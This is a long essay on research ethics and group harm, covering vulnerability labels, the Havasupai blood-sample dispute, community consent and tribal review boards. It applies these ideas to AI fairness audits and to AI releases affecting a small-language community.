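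A month later the hotel joins a study of sleep and night work. Her manager hands out wristbands that record heart rate and movement, and will see each employee's results. Her permit now matters a great deal. She may not dare refuse her manager, and the form explaining her right to refuse is in a language she can barely read. The data might also reveal her pregnancy. If the manager finds an excuse to dismiss her, she could lose her permit, and with it her medical care, while pregnant. Most of this cascade depends on the manager's role. The committee should require the researchers to recruit staff themselves, in languages the staff can read, and to keep participants' names and data from the hotel. A committee that relied on the label "pregnant" would have given her the same protection in both studies, and might have spent its time on whether a wristband could harm the fetus.

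*Exploring layers of vulnerability during COVID-19* (Tran, Duwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case outside research. Tran and colleagues asked 16 local informants in Indonesia, Nepal and Vietnam which groups were vulnerable, and interviewed 93 people. The informants named groups such as health workers, people with other illnesses and poor people. They missed "May" (a pseudonym), a healthy young restaurant worker in Vietnam with a stable job. She caught COVID-19 when people there greatly feared the infected. Her landlady evicted her while she was in hospital, and she lost her job. Long afterwards, she was still afraid to tell her new employer that she had been ill. "Thanh", who ran a company with hundreds of employees, went to the same hospital, also with COVID-19. He saw the danger to his reputation at once and started a blog about his travels and health to head off rumours.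 When he came home, his neighbours celebrated with him. Tran and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate Luna's concepts, so they don't show how often a list would miss someone like May.

Luna's method would have identified her as vulnerable in advance only if someone had foreseen how strong the stigma would be. *Layered vulnerability and researchers’ responsibilities*, which deals with Kenyan adolescents living with HIV, concedes that some sources of vulnerability may become clear only once a study is under way. That is awkward for committees, which do most of their work before a study starts.

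### What a list is good for

With a list of vulnerable groups, a committee that has a dozen protocols to read can quickly spot one that recruits prisoners. Working out the layers of vulnerability for every kind of participant takes time and local knowledge that many committees lack.

A list also limits self-serving judgement. Hurst wants researchers to state in the protocol who is vulnerable, what protections they plan and why recruiting these people is justified. But a researcher who needs 200 volunteers has an incentive to conclude that inmates at a nearby prison are under no particular pressure. The committee can disagree, though most of what it knows about the prison comes from the researcher. A rule that covers all prisoners applies whatever the researcher concludes. It will sometimes protect prisoners who don't need it, just as a minimum driving age excludes some careful fifteen-year-olds.

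Kwek (2017) defends labelled groups on more philosophical grounds in *The indispensability of labelled groups to vulnerability in bioethics*. Kwek accepts that group membership shouldn't settle by itself whether someone is vulnerable, but argues that familiar groups are useful as examples to reason from. Bioethicists usually apply general principles or compare a new case with settled ones, and sometimes neither method gives a clear answer (Symons, in *Vulnerable populations*). Suppose a committee can't decide whether soldiers may join a vaccine trial that their commander supports. It can ask how far they resemble prisoners, a group that everyone understands has difficulty refusing. The comparison works only if the committee also examines the differences, for example that many soldiers chose to enlist.

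These are good reasons to keep some lists, but their strength depends on how being listed changes a review. *Vulnerability as a Regulatory Category in Human Subject Research* (2009) argues that there is little agreement on what vulnerability means and, more importantly, on how a finding of vulnerability should change a review. The American rules on prisoners are clear on the second point, since they specify who must sit on the committee and what it must find. Critics are right to object to a guideline that names twenty groups and asks for "special protection", because it gives a committee almost nothing to do.

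### Do the same objections apply to AI audits?

Auditors who look for unfair treatment by an AI model usually start from broad categories such as race or gender. They may send the model prompts that differ only in a name or dialect associated with a group, and compare the answers. In *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, Cha (2026) argues that such audits assume that members of a group experience harm in similar ways. They also tend to assume that harm stays the same over time and that evaluators can specify it outside real use.

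All three assumptions are harder to defend when a system adapts to each user. An auditor who tests a model with no memory of earlier conversations may never see the answer a long-time user gets. One user may find an answer thoughtful while another from the same demographic group finds the same answer demeaning, and a low income may make it hurtful in a further way. A person's view can also change over time. Cha imagines a user who likes getting food suggestions from their own culture but later sees them as stereotyping.

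Developers might respond by letting the system learn what each user finds harmful. Cha thinks this would be unfair to minorities, because users whose expectations differ from the system's defaults would get more bad answers, have to correct it more often and reveal more about themselves. Cha would rather let users flag a harmful answer during a conversation and, if they wish, explain the harm. Users could also adopt, reject or edit descriptions of harm written by people with similar experiences, so that nobody has to explain everything from scratch. Communities would still have a role, provided that the system shows their internal disagreements and doesn't treat any one description as official.

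Cha's position paper reports no audit of its own, but it cites psychological studies in which people from the same group disagree about what is offensive. The criticism is sound for the ambiguous cases it addresses. Cha explicitly sets aside slurs and open stereotypes and considers only harms that users can notice and report, but many harms are hidden from the people they affect. If an employer's model ranks applicants with certain surnames lower, each applicant sees only a rejection. Somebody has to compare the groups to find the pattern, and a rough category is good enough for that. The comparison doesn't assume that all members of a group fare alike, just as a higher rate of lung cancer among smokers doesn't imply that every smoker has it.

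An evaluation can also sort users by circumstances, much as Luna would. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers to health and money questions from three leading models of the time. Professionals in those fields invented users with low, medium and high vulnerability, considering debt, isolation, chronic illness and access to resources together. Another model then rated the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale, with and without the user's profile. The answers scored about 5 ("safe") without a profile, but the same answers scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") with the profiles of highly vulnerable users. When the questions included up to five facts about the user, the new answers scored close to 4, which still left a gap of about one point.

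The researchers didn't check the ratings against human experts, and three invented people per level for each topic can't represent the public, so the exact scores mean little. But the effect went in the same direction for all three models and both subjects, and a test based only on an average user would have missed it. Kempermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method would be hard to scale up, because the combinations of users and situations soon become unmanageable. The method also lets a developer pick profiles that its model handles well. Fixed categories that someone else chose beforehand are a useful check on this, for the same reason that a fixed rule about prisoners is useful.

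Levine's complaint about narrowness may be the most useful for developers. Even a detailed audit by group can divert attention from dangers in the model or the release itself. Developers could borrow the idea of special scrutiny and review more closely any release that is new in kind or hard to reverse, whoever the users are.

The critics have made blanket labels very hard to defend. A reviewer can't infer from someone's group that they are incapable, in danger or better left out. But all of these arguments rely on differences between members, which don't determine what may happen to the group as a whole. The 40,000 speakers of the small language differ in age, income and schooling, and disagree about whether they want the model. Their children might stop learning the language even if a careful assessment of each speaker found that hardly any of them were vulnerable in Hurst's or Luna's sense.

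## What it means to harm a group

People who say that a study or product harmed a group may mean that it hurt individuals because they belong to the group, or that it damaged the group itself. Hausman (2007), in *Group Risks, Risks to Groups, and Group Engagement in Genetics Research*, distinguishes the two. If an insurer turns a woman down because geneticists have found a disease to be common in her ethnic group, she is harmed as a member of that group. Hausman treats damage to the group itself as harm to a structured group, which has a continuing existence, an organisation and interests of its own. The usual example is a tribe with a government, since it can lose a land claim or a source of income that belongs to no single member.

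### Harm from the process and harm from the results

*Protecting Groups from Genetic Research* (Hausman, 2008) also distinguishes harm from doing the research from harm from its results. Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of harm. *Genetic Research* (2008), a blog summary of the paper, lists Hausman's names for them.

| | From the research process | From the results |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, as members | Stigmatising: people think less of members because researchers are studying the group at all | Stereotyping: an insurer refuses a member because it believes a genetic risk is common in the group |
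| A structured group | Disrupting: taking tissue samples has a ritual meaning and weakens the group's solidarity | Undermining: the findings refute the group's beliefs about its origins or cost it a commercial opportunity |

Hausman thinks disrupting harms are fairly rare in genetic research and stigmatising ones more common. The source of a harm affects what researchers can do about it. They may be able to avoid a disrupting harm by collecting saliva instead of blood. An undermining harm depends on their findings, which they don't know when they start. Hausman doubts that ethics committees are the right bodies to regulate such risks.

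The categories overlap at one point. Hausman counts findings that justify discrimination among the undermining harms to the group, although the people who then lose jobs or insurance are individual members. A single finding can easily harm both the group and its members.

Hausman also mentions groups that nobody knows of until research identifies them, such as the carriers of a newly discovered gene variant. Nobody can consult such a group beforehand. AI developers have a similar problem when a hiring model gives lower scores to everyone with a certain pattern of job changes, because those applicants don't know they have anything in common.

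### Established communities and unstructured groups

*Human Subjects Protections in Community-Engaged Research* (Ross, Loup and colleagues, 2010) applies Hausman's ideas to studies in which a community works with the researchers as a partner. It reserves the word "community" for groups with their own organisation and leadership. A neighbourhood Hispanic association is an established community, because it exists whether or not anyone studies it. The obese patients of a hospital system are an unstructured group, as are African Americans as a whole, despite the common phrase "the African American community". People can belong to an unstructured group without feeling any connection to it, or even while rejecting it.

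Ross and colleagues also consider risks to agency, a person's or group's ability to make their own decisions. They ask how the research process, its results and the loss of agency could each affect an individual participant, the members of a group (including those who never took part) and the community as a whole. For example, a participant loses agency when researchers take her blood for a cholesterol study and then use it in a genetic study of aggression. Group members lose some agency when their leader promises the community's cooperation and they feel unable to refuse. The community as a whole loses agency when researchers override its leaders.

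In one example, researchers in an isolated Greek community identified carriers of sickle-cell anaemia, a condition that people there considered very undesirable. Families began to insist that their children find out whether a possible husband or wife was a carrier, which disrupted the way the community arranged marriages. In another, a study found that old people in a Navajo community were being neglected, and the findings led to self-criticism and discord.

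Ross and colleagues hold that the risk to a community is not simply the sum of the risks to its members, though they don't argue for this at length. One could try to describe their Greek example entirely in terms of individuals, by listing the carriers who could no longer find a spouse and others like them. The Navajo study raises a different problem. Discord may have been bad for the community's solidarity but good for old people whose relatives were neglecting them, so a reviewer who counted only the damage to the community would have missed the people who most needed help.

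Ross and colleagues also hold that only groups with some organisation can themselves be harmed. An unstructured group can become organised, for instance if the obese patients form an association, and it is then open to new harms such as a split in its leadership. The restriction makes sense for leadership disputes, but much less for languages. The 40,000 speakers in the earlier example may have no council or association, and their language could still disappear. A group needs organisation to sign an agreement or own land, but people can share something valuable without it.

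### The Havasupai blood samples

All these kinds of harm come up in the best-known American dispute about research on a group, which involved the Havasupai, a tribe of about 650 people who live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon. Around 1990, 45% of the men and 50% of the women had diabetes, according to *Lessons from Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona State University Board of Regents* (Drabiak-Syed, 2010), which relies heavily on an investigation that the university and the tribe jointly commissioned from a lawyer. In 1989 a member of the tribe asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, for help. Martin brought in Therese Markow, a geneticist, who also wanted to study schizophrenia. Martin told her that the tribe would not be interested.

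Martin told the tribal council that the research was about diabetes. From 1990 to 1994, the team took blood from about 200 people. During roughly the first year, more than 100 of them signed a form that gave the purpose as studying "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", although the tribe understood the project to be about diabetes. The next collector, Daniel Benyshek, explained the diabetes project aloud and asked only for spoken consent. Markow disputes this, and maintains that Benyshek collected written forms and that they must have been lost in a move. The gene variant the team tested had no link with diabetes in the tribe. According to *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty*, the researchers gave up the diabetes work in 1991 without telling the tribe what they had concluded. If that date is right, Benyshek kept describing a diabetes study to donors for up to three years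 after it had ended.

Meanwhile, researchers at Arizona State and elsewhere used the blood to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. Fifteen of the 23 papers and dissertations that used the samples dealt with these subjects. In a 1991 grant application, Markow put the rate of schizophrenia among the Havasupai at 7%, compared with 1% in other populations. A pharmacist who oversaw medical services in the village knew of no study that could have produced that figure.

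The tribe found out in 2003, when Martin invited Carletta Tilousi, a Havasupai student at the university, to hear a doctoral student present work on migration. Tilousi asked whether the presenter had the tribe's permission. The presenter did not, and had assumed that Markow had arranged everything. The council banished the university's employees from the reservation, and in 2004 the tribe and some of its members sued.

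No court decided what had happened. A federal judge dismissed several of the claims early, and a state court later threw out both cases because of how the plaintiffs had given notice of them. An appeals court disagreed with the state court in 2008 (*Havasupai Tribe v. Ariz. Board of Regents*, AZAPP Blog). The plaintiffs had asked for $50 million. In April 2010 the university's governing board agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members and to work with the tribe on health, education and economic development (*Settlement Agreement Ends 20-Year Case Over Disputed Use of Tribal Blood Samples*, Bloomberg Law, 2010). The settlement, which set no legal precedent, also required the university to return the blood.

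Markow has consistently denied wrongdoing. She called the work "good science" and argued that the form allowed research on any disease or behavioural problem. That reading is defensible for the schizophrenia research, but it is hard to see how it covers research into where the tribe's ancestors came from. It also does not account for what the people drawing blood had told the donors.

### Sorting the harms

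The failure of consent wronged each donor, and it would have been just as wrong if the blood had come from 200 strangers in Phoenix. The federal judge took the narrower view that the donors had known they were agreeing to a blood draw. Under the rule the judge applied, even a lie about the purpose would not have cancelled that agreement. Drabiak-Syed objects that the court should have used research standards, which require a team to explain what a study is for. That seems right ethically, though it doesn't settle how specific the explanation must be. Mello and Wolf (2010), in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case*, point out that the settlement left open what counts as adequate consent when researchers store samples for later, unrelated studies.

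Stigma could affect all 650 members, including the 450 or so who gave no blood. Bill Freeman, a physician who had worked for the Indian Health Service, remarked that nobody wants to be known as "the crazy tribe". Removing the donors' names did not prevent this, because some of the samples Markow sent to other laboratories carried the prefix "HAV". Markow conceded that the prefix gave away the tribe but said it identified no individual. In a schizophrenia study of such a small population, naming the tribe is enough to stigmatize its members. Some plaintiffs also said they had become afraid to visit the local clinic, which is dangerous where half the adults have diabetes. Drabiak-Syed does not report measurements of either effect, so their size is unknown.

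The harm from contradicting the tribe's account of its origins is harder to classify. The Havasupai traditionally believe that their people originated in the Grand Canyon, but the migration research traced their ancestors to Asia. Ross and colleagues treat this as a threat to the community's identity, and it closely matches Hausman's undermining harm. The tribe may also have had a practical worry, since Laurance (2010), in *Havasupai blood case marks a loss for science*, wrote that its members feared the findings could weaken their claim to tribal lands.

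A true finding arguably doesn't injure people merely by contradicting their religion. Geologists, for example, don't wrong anyone by dating rocks. It is also unclear how much these papers changed what any Havasupai believed, since scientists had already believed for decades that the first Americans came from Asia. But in Hurst's terms, the tribe could have been wronged even if nobody's faith was shaken, because the researchers used the tribe's own blood as the evidence after people had given it for something else. A journalist whom Drabiak-Syed cites compared this to collecting blood from Christians in Nazareth for diabetes research and then using it to tell them that Jesus never existed.

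The blood itself also mattered, because the Havasupai believe that the dead cannot join the spirits if part of the body is missing at burial. By the time of the settlement, 32 donors had died. "Their spirits will no longer be locked in a cooler," Tilousi told the journalist Usborne. According to one of the tribe's lawyers, university officials had said during mediation that there were "no broken bones". The people harmed here were individuals, the dead donors and their families, but an outsider could not have recognised the harm without knowing what the tribe believes.

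Better consent forms would have dealt with only part of the problem. If all 200 donors had read and signed a form that was honest about the research on schizophrenia and migration, nobody would have misused their consent. But the other 450 members would still have faced the stigma, and the research would still have contradicted the tribe's account of its origins.

### Do only individuals matter?

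Philosophers disagree about whether damage to a group is ever bad apart from its effects on people. Michael Hartney, in *Some Confusions Concerning Collective Rights* (1991), argued that communities are valuable only for what they contribute to the lives of individuals. Someone who holds this view can take the Havasupai case very seriously, but will want to know which people were worse off or wronged, and how. The Navajo study shows the appeal of this view, because if solidarity counted for its own sake, a community could weigh it against the complaints of its neglected old people.

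However, people can have some of the things they value only together. Denise Réaume, in *Individuals, Groups, and Rights to Public Goods* (1988), distinguished ordinary public goods from participatory ones. A person walking home alone can enjoy street lighting, which is an ordinary public good. Nobody can enjoy a conversation, a team sport or a living language alone, because other people's participation is part of what makes it good. The last speaker of a language may remember every word and still have lost nearly everything the language was for. Réaume concluded that any right to such a good must belong to the group, since one person can't have a right to everyone else's participation.

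In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz tied collective rights more closely to individuals. He held that a group has a right to a public good if its members' combined interests in that good are enough to put others under a duty, but no single member's interest would be. For example, a government might be obliged to build a school in the small language if 40,000 speakers want one, though it wouldn't be obliged to build one for a single speaker. Every interest counted belongs to a person, so Raz's definition is compatible with Hartney's view about what is valuable.

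Will Kymlicka gives a different reason for protecting a culture, based on individual freedom. In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), he argues that people can choose how to live only if they have options that make sense to them, and that a shared language and way of life give options their meaning. He therefore describes a culture as a context of choice. Members of a majority keep theirs without extra effort, because schools, courts and employers already use their language. Members of a minority have to work to keep theirs, through no fault of their own, and Kymlicka thinks fairness can therefore require language rights or self-government. He does not extend this argument to rules that stop members from questioning their traditions or leaving the group.

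Jeremy Waldron had attacked an earlier version of this argument in *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992). Waldron agreed that people need cultural material to make choices but denied that it has to come from a single culture. Children learn about courage from Bible stories, Roman myths and Grimm's fairy tales, and can build a good life from such pieces. Waldron also warned that people trying to preserve a culture may preserve only their favourite version of it, even though cultures have always borrowed and changed. Kymlicka replied that a child who reads Grimm in English isn't moving between cultures, because those tales have become part of English-speaking culture.

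On language, Kymlicka has the stronger argument in that exchange, because the stories have to reach the child in some language. But his argument supports the small-language community less than it may appear to, because most of the 40,000 speakers also know the national language, and grandchildren who grow up in it will have a full, though different, context of choice. His argument is strongest for people who could not easily switch languages, such as an old man who has prayed and joked in the small language all his life. Réaume's point about participatory goods better explains why the younger, bilingual speakers might also lose something.

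### Groups that hold rights of their own

Some philosophers think certain groups have rights of their own. Groups routinely have legal rights. For example, universities own buildings and companies sue each other. In *Havasupai Tribe of the Havasupai Reservation v. Arizona Board of Regents* (Arizona Court of Appeals, 2008), the tribe brought its own case alongside those of its members. It is harder to say whether a group can also have a moral claim that doesn't reduce to the claims of its members.

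Those who think a group itself can be harmed usually start from groups that act. A tribal council, unlike a crowd, can consider reasons, make a decision and change it later. On this basis, *Group agents, moral competence and duty-bearers* holds that an organised group with an accepted decision procedure may have duties, while a rioting mob can't have any as a group. Having duties doesn't imply that a group can be wronged, but many who accept groups as agents also believe that they can suffer moral harm. *Three Arguments Against Institutional Conscientious Objection, and Why They Are (Metaphysically) Unconvincing* defends that possibility and acknowledges that the underlying questions are contested.

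The council's role in the Havasupai case is the best evidence for this position. The council had authorised a diabetes study, but the researchers used the blood for other purposes. Even if every donor had welcomed the migration research, the researchers would still have ignored the tribe's governing council. Hartney could reply that the council's authority matters because the Havasupai govern themselves through it. Both sides would tell the researchers to go back to the council, so an ethics committee would rarely need to decide which side is right.

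### Collective harm without a group mind

Members of a community can seriously harm each other through choices that look harmless one at a time. In an invented example, a community of 10,000 people shares a language. A developer offers an AI assistant that works in the dominant language, and each member who switches to it gains 5 units of well-being through better answers and less effort. Each switch also lowers the well-being of every member, including the one who switches, by 0.001 units, because it leaves one fewer person to write to and read in the shared language.

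A member who switches gains 5 units and loses 0.001 from their own switch. This leaves them 4.999 units better off whatever the others do, so all 10,000 members switch. Each member then loses 10 units from the 10,000 switches combined and ends up 5 units worse off than before the assistant was introduced.

| Members who have switched | Each switcher, compared with the start | Each of the others | Whole community |
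|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4.999 | −0.001 | −5 |
| 1,000 | +4 | −1 | −5,000 |
| 5,000 | 0 | −5 | −25,000 |
| 10,000 | −5 | – | −50,000 |

The community loses from the first switch, because one person gains 5 units while 10,000 people lose 0.001 each, or 10 in total. Yet nobody will want to go back, because at the bottom of the table, a member who returned to the shared language on their own would lose 5 units and regain 0.001.

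A reviewer who examined users one at a time would record a benefit in every case. Asking the other members about any particular switch wouldn't reveal the harm either, since nobody notices a thousandth of a unit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that it is a mistake to disregard effects because they are too small to perceive, when many of them together make people much worse off. The reviewer has to add up the effects of all the switches on all the members.

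This example doesn't require a group mind, a group right or even a leader. Individuals bear the whole loss, so Hartney would have to count it. The harm is collective because it reaches them through something they share and no member can avoid it by choosing differently, though in a sense it is still only harm to many individuals.

This result depends on the numbers, however. If each switch took 0.0004 units from every member instead of 0.001, the language would decline just as far, but each member would lose 4 units, gain 5 and end up 1 ahead. The example also assumes that everyone values the language equally. If 4,000 of the members didn't care about it, they would each end up 5 units ahead, while the other 6,000 would each end up 5 behind. In a real community, the losses would also rise less evenly. A language might decline little while its schools stay open and a great deal when the last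 one closes.

The calculation covers only people who already spoke the language. Children born later, who grow up speaking only the dominant language, would never have had the 10 units to lose. If the reviewer asked them in thirty years how the assistant had affected their lives, most might say it had helped them a great deal.

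## Who can speak for a community

No speaker of a language can agree to its decline on behalf of all the others. If reviewers want to know whether a community accepts a release, they have to decide how much power to give the community and who can answer for it. Health researchers face both questions when they work with a tribe, a village or a group of patients, and they have tried several procedures.

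### From informing to control

The weakest procedure is to tell a community about a project that the researchers have already planned. Researchers who consult a community ask for suggestions and criticism without promising to act on them. In a partnership, members of the community take part in decisions from start to finish. *How should communities be meaningfully engaged (if at all) when setting priorities* separates these three levels. A community can also have the power to refuse a project, or can run the review itself under its own rules. For the language with 40,000 speakers, the levels might look like this:

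| | What happens before the release | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | The developer announces its plans in the small language | The developer |
| Consultation | The developer asks speakers to comment on a draft plan | The developer |
| Partnership | Speakers and developer decide together on data, tests and launch | Whoever their agreement names |
| Consent | The developer asks a body that represents the speakers for permission | That body |
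| Control | The community sets the rules and owns the data or the model | The community |

*Beginning community engagement at a busy biomedical research programme*, which describes a research centre in Kenya, cites a ranking in which informing and consulting are classed as "tokenistic". That label is harsh for consultation, which can change a project a great deal if the researchers listen, but the community has no remedy if they don't.

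American emergency research relies on community consultation because patients who have just collapsed can't consent. Since 1996 the Food and Drug Administration has let some trials enrol them without consent. According to *Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice*, the condition must be life-threatening, existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and there must be too little time to obtain consent. The researchers must also consult the community and disclose the trial publicly. Steel (2026) points out in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* that they have to consider what people tell them but needn't comply with it. Consultation also isn't a proxy for consent, and it can't make an unethical study ethical (*Use of deferred consent for severely ill children*).

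Like emergency researchers, AI developers affect people whose consent they can't collect one by one. But emergency researchers may rely on community consultation instead of individual consent only under strict conditions, and a developer planning a homework helper can't claim there is no time to ask.

### Weijer's framework

Charles Weijer, a Canadian bioethicist, proposed adding a principle of respect for communities to the three principles of the Belmont Report. Researchers would have a duty to respect a community's values and interests and, where possible, to protect it from harm. With Ezekiel Emanuel, Weijer (2000), in *Protecting Communities in Biomedical Research*, set out five steps for deciding what this requires:

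1. Identify the characteristics of communities that matter for research, such as a shared culture, a government or a way of reaching the members.
2. Use these characteristics to sort communities into types.
3. List the protections that a community could have.
4. Work out which characteristics each protection depends on.
5. Choose suitable protections for each type of community.

A community can give consent only if some authority is entitled to give it, as a mayor, a legislature or a tribal council may be. Consultation requires less, since people can represent a community's views fairly without having power over its members. Depending on the community, researchers may therefore need both consent and consultation, consultation alone, or nothing beyond the usual protection of individuals.

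Weijer and Goldsand (1999), in *Protecting Communities in Research*, examined whether the strongest rules could apply to other kinds of communities. They found 23 protections in guidelines for research with aboriginal communities, covering every stage from planning to publication. The whole list might suit the Amish, who are very cohesive, but only some of it would suit Ashkenazi Jews, who share a history but have no government that could sign an agreement for all of them.

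It can be hard to tell who has the authority to consent for a group. Gallo, Weijer and colleagues (2012), in *What is the role and authority of gatekeepers in cluster randomized trials*, examined trials that assign whole villages, schools or clinics to a treatment. Researchers in such trials often ask a "gatekeeper", such as a chief or a head teacher, to agree for everyone. Only 69 of 300 published trials clearly identified a gatekeeper, but 95% of the 181 trial authors who replied to a survey said they had used one. In one Canadian study of a school exercise programme, teachers agreed to the programme for their pupils whether or not the parents had agreed to let researchers assess their children.

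Gallo and colleagues think gatekeepers generally have no right to consent for competent adults, who haven't authorised them to and whose wishes they may not know. A gatekeeper can give permission for the community if members understand the role to include such decisions and are largely satisfied with how the gatekeeper makes them, but each participant must still consent separately. If nobody has this authority, researchers shouldn't ask anyone for the community's permission, but they can consult its members through public meetings, religious and civic organisations, or radio.

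The 40,000 speakers may have a language society, a few well-known writers and a radio station, but none of these can speak for everyone. On this view, a developer that gets the society's signature has only the society's opinion. The developer should also consult other speakers, and shouldn't announce that the community has agreed.

### Tribal review boards

Many Native American tribes have governments, and some run their own review boards. Saunkeah, who chairs the board of the Chickasaw Nation's health department, describes it in *Extending Research Protections to Tribal Communities*. The Nation set up a research review board in 1998, and the health department's ethics committee has been federally registered since 2004. Its members include doctors, a lawyer, a bioethicist, community members without scientific training, and representatives for language, culture and history.

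A university team that wants to study diabetes among the Chickasaw first talks to the Nation's research office, which checks whether the project fits the Nation's priorities. The administration must approve the project, and the team must negotiate a contract before the Nation's board reviews the project. Approval from the university's own committee doesn't replace any of these steps. The Nation owns the resulting data, and any later use needs new approval. The team may not present its results as true of the whole tribe. If Arizona State's researchers had worked under such rules, they would have needed the Havasupai's permission before using diabetes samples to study migration.

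Saunkeah and colleagues justify these powers by extending the Belmont principles. They broaden respect for persons to include respect for a tribe's sovereignty, its right to govern itself. They recast justice and beneficence as solidarity, the members' shared responsibility for the tribe's survival and flourishing, which gives tribal review its moral legitimacy. Siddiqui and Sharp, in *Beyond the Belmont Report*, agree that the tribe should decide but would drop the Belmont principles. They want tribes to write new guidelines from their own traditions, because principles designed around individual choice will keep distorting any guidelines based on them.

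Federal rules require federally funded researchers to obey written tribal laws. The Navajo Nation has a research code and a review board, and requires researchers to accept its civil courts' jurisdiction over their work (*Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty*). In 2018, the Arizona Board of Regents, which had settled with the Havasupai in 2010, adopted a policy on consulting tribes. *Partnership for Native American Cancer Prevention* notes that tribal authority extends to data without names and to aggregate data, which can also damage a tribe's reputation.

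Giving a tribe this much control slows research, and a board that must approve every publication could suppress a true finding that embarrasses the tribe's leaders. Tribes have good reason to want this power, because outsiders have usually been the ones to publish damaging claims without asking, but it also puts members at risk.

Canada's national research policy addresses that risk. Chapter 9 requires researchers to seek engagement with an Indigenous community when a study is likely to affect the community's welfare, and lets the two sides decide what form the engagement takes. But it allows research that critically examines Indigenous governments without the usual involvement of their leaders. Chapter 4.7 of Australia's National Statement requires evidence that the relevant Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities support a project. "Cultural continuity" is among its core values,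 so a committee can take into account the loss of a shared way of life even when each participant is treated well.

### Consulting after recruitment has begun

The *All of Us* programme of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which aims to collect health data from at least a million people, consulted tribal governments too late. The organisations recruiting for it had already started work in areas with large Native populations, according to *A systematic review of responsible stewardship of research and health data*. The programme then hastily formed a tribal advisory committee. Tribal leaders objected to the recruitment and asked who would control the data and how else researchers might use them (*Genetic research with Indigenous Peoples*). During formal consultation with the tribes, the programme did not give outside researchers the data of participants who identified as Native American.

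Each of these people had consented, and some presumably wanted scientists to use their data. The programme still treated their consent as insufficient, because findings about them could affect tribes that had agreed to nothing. Holding back the data meant the tribes could be consulted before publication, while they could still influence its release.

Withholding data can also hurt the people it protects. *Issues With Variability in Electronic Health Record Data About Race and Ethnicity* describes a national COVID-19 database in which researchers could not access data on Native patients. The NIH centre responsible began consulting tribes in December 2021, well into the pandemic. The Urban Indian Health Institute had complained that ordinary data collection was already causing a "gross undercount" of the disease's impact on Native people. Consulting tribes earlier would have reduced both problems.

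### Unclear boundaries

The American bioethicist Eric Juengst opposed the idea of group permission in *Groups as Gatekeepers to Genomic Research* (1998). He argued that geneticists can't get permission in advance from the groups they study, because those groups are breeding populations that nobody can identify until the research is under way. Geneticists could ask a recognised tribe instead, but the tribe would then stand in for a wider population and attract risks that properly belong to that whole population.

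This objection is strong when a study's subject is human ancestry. It is weak against the Havasupai council's claim to control a diabetes study on its own reservation, where everyone knew which tribe was involved. Languages fall in between. Linguists can usually say which language a text is in, but speakers may disagree about whether a dialect is a separate language, and people who understand a language without speaking it may feel it's theirs too.

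Steel finds a related problem in a French trial that gave gay men an antibiotic to prevent sexually transmitted infections. The trial could affect gay men who didn't take part, which seems to give them some claim to a say. But it could also increase antibiotic resistance, which would affect everyone in France who has sex. If people outside the trial have a claim, it is hard to decide which of them to exclude. They can't all have a veto, because if everyone affected by an action could veto it, people could do almost nothing, including drive a car.

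Steel concludes that researchers who obey the laws of a reasonably democratic country already have the community's permission. Consultation can still improve a study, and governments may choose to require it. Steel makes an exception where a state is so indifferent or abusive towards a community that the state can't speak for it, but wants to keep that exception narrow. Steel argues that a broader exception would also undermine taxes, zoning and food safety rules.

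The argument is less persuasive in the small-language case. The speakers have far more at stake than their neighbours, so there is a fairly natural boundary for the group. Many states also spent generations discouraging minority languages, and a national parliament may pay little attention to a community of 40,000. Following American law also doesn't give a developer in California permission from a community in Papua New Guinea. The developer would have to rely on Papua New Guinea's laws, which may not cover AI.

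### Leaders, dissenters and people who have moved away

Even a community with clear boundaries and recognised leaders may not be able to speak freely. *Perceptions of consent, permission structures and approaches to the community* reports interviews in north-west Cameroon, where a local ruler called the *fon* has great authority. Most interviewees thought the *fon* should consent to research first. A scientist who had worked there said that people tend to accept when leaders ask them to take part. Each villager may then sign a consent form, but the signature is weak evidence that they chose freely.

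A leader's refusal can also harm members. Under Gallo and colleagues' rules, a community's refusal stops researchers from recruiting anyone there, including people who would have wanted the treatment. If the leaders of a language community rejected a speech model because it might corrupt the language, a blind speaker could lose the only tool that reads letters aloud in that language. Kymlicka's defence of minority rights doesn't extend to restrictions on a group's own members, and it would be reasonable to limit a leader's veto in the same way. For example, leaders could control how people use the community's archive without forbidding anyone to use a model.

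A community's leaders may not be able to speak for all its members. Siddiqui and Sharp cite an estimate that about 71% of Native Americans live in urban settings, where a tribal government may not represent them. The United States recognises 574 tribes, but about 400 others lack federal recognition (*Navigating University Openness in Research Policy Inconsistent with Indigenous Data Sovereignty*), which makes it harder for them to enforce rules on researchers. People may also belong to several communities at once, as *Grand Challenges in Global Health* points out. A Navajo nurse in Phoenix who is active in her church could have three sets of leaders, none of whom she chose to represent her on medical research.

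These are reasons to consult people outside the leadership, as Siddiqui and Sharp recommend, but they aren't good reasons to ignore a tribal council. Researchers obey the laws of national governments even though those governments also have citizens who live abroad or voted for someone else.

Hausman accepts the case for using community engagement to prevent some harms to groups, but not others (*Protecting Groups from Genetic Research*). Engagement can also do harm. Steel recounts two trials, planned in the early 2000s, of a daily pill to prevent HIV. In Cambodia, researchers held many public meetings. A sex workers' union demanded insurance that would continue after the trial, but the NIH couldn't commit money that far ahead. The researchers pursued the issue out of public view, so people at the meetings felt stonewalled. In Cameroon, the team had interviewed likely participants but kept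 their identities private, and critics suspected a cover-up. Rumours spread that the pill contained HIV. The authorities in both countries cancelled the trials.

These cases suggest that researchers should know which demands they can meet before they invite any. They don't show that consultation was a mistake, because poor communication and sensational reporting caused much of the harm. A developer that consults a divided language community could also deepen the division just by choosing whom to invite.

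### Indigenous control of language data

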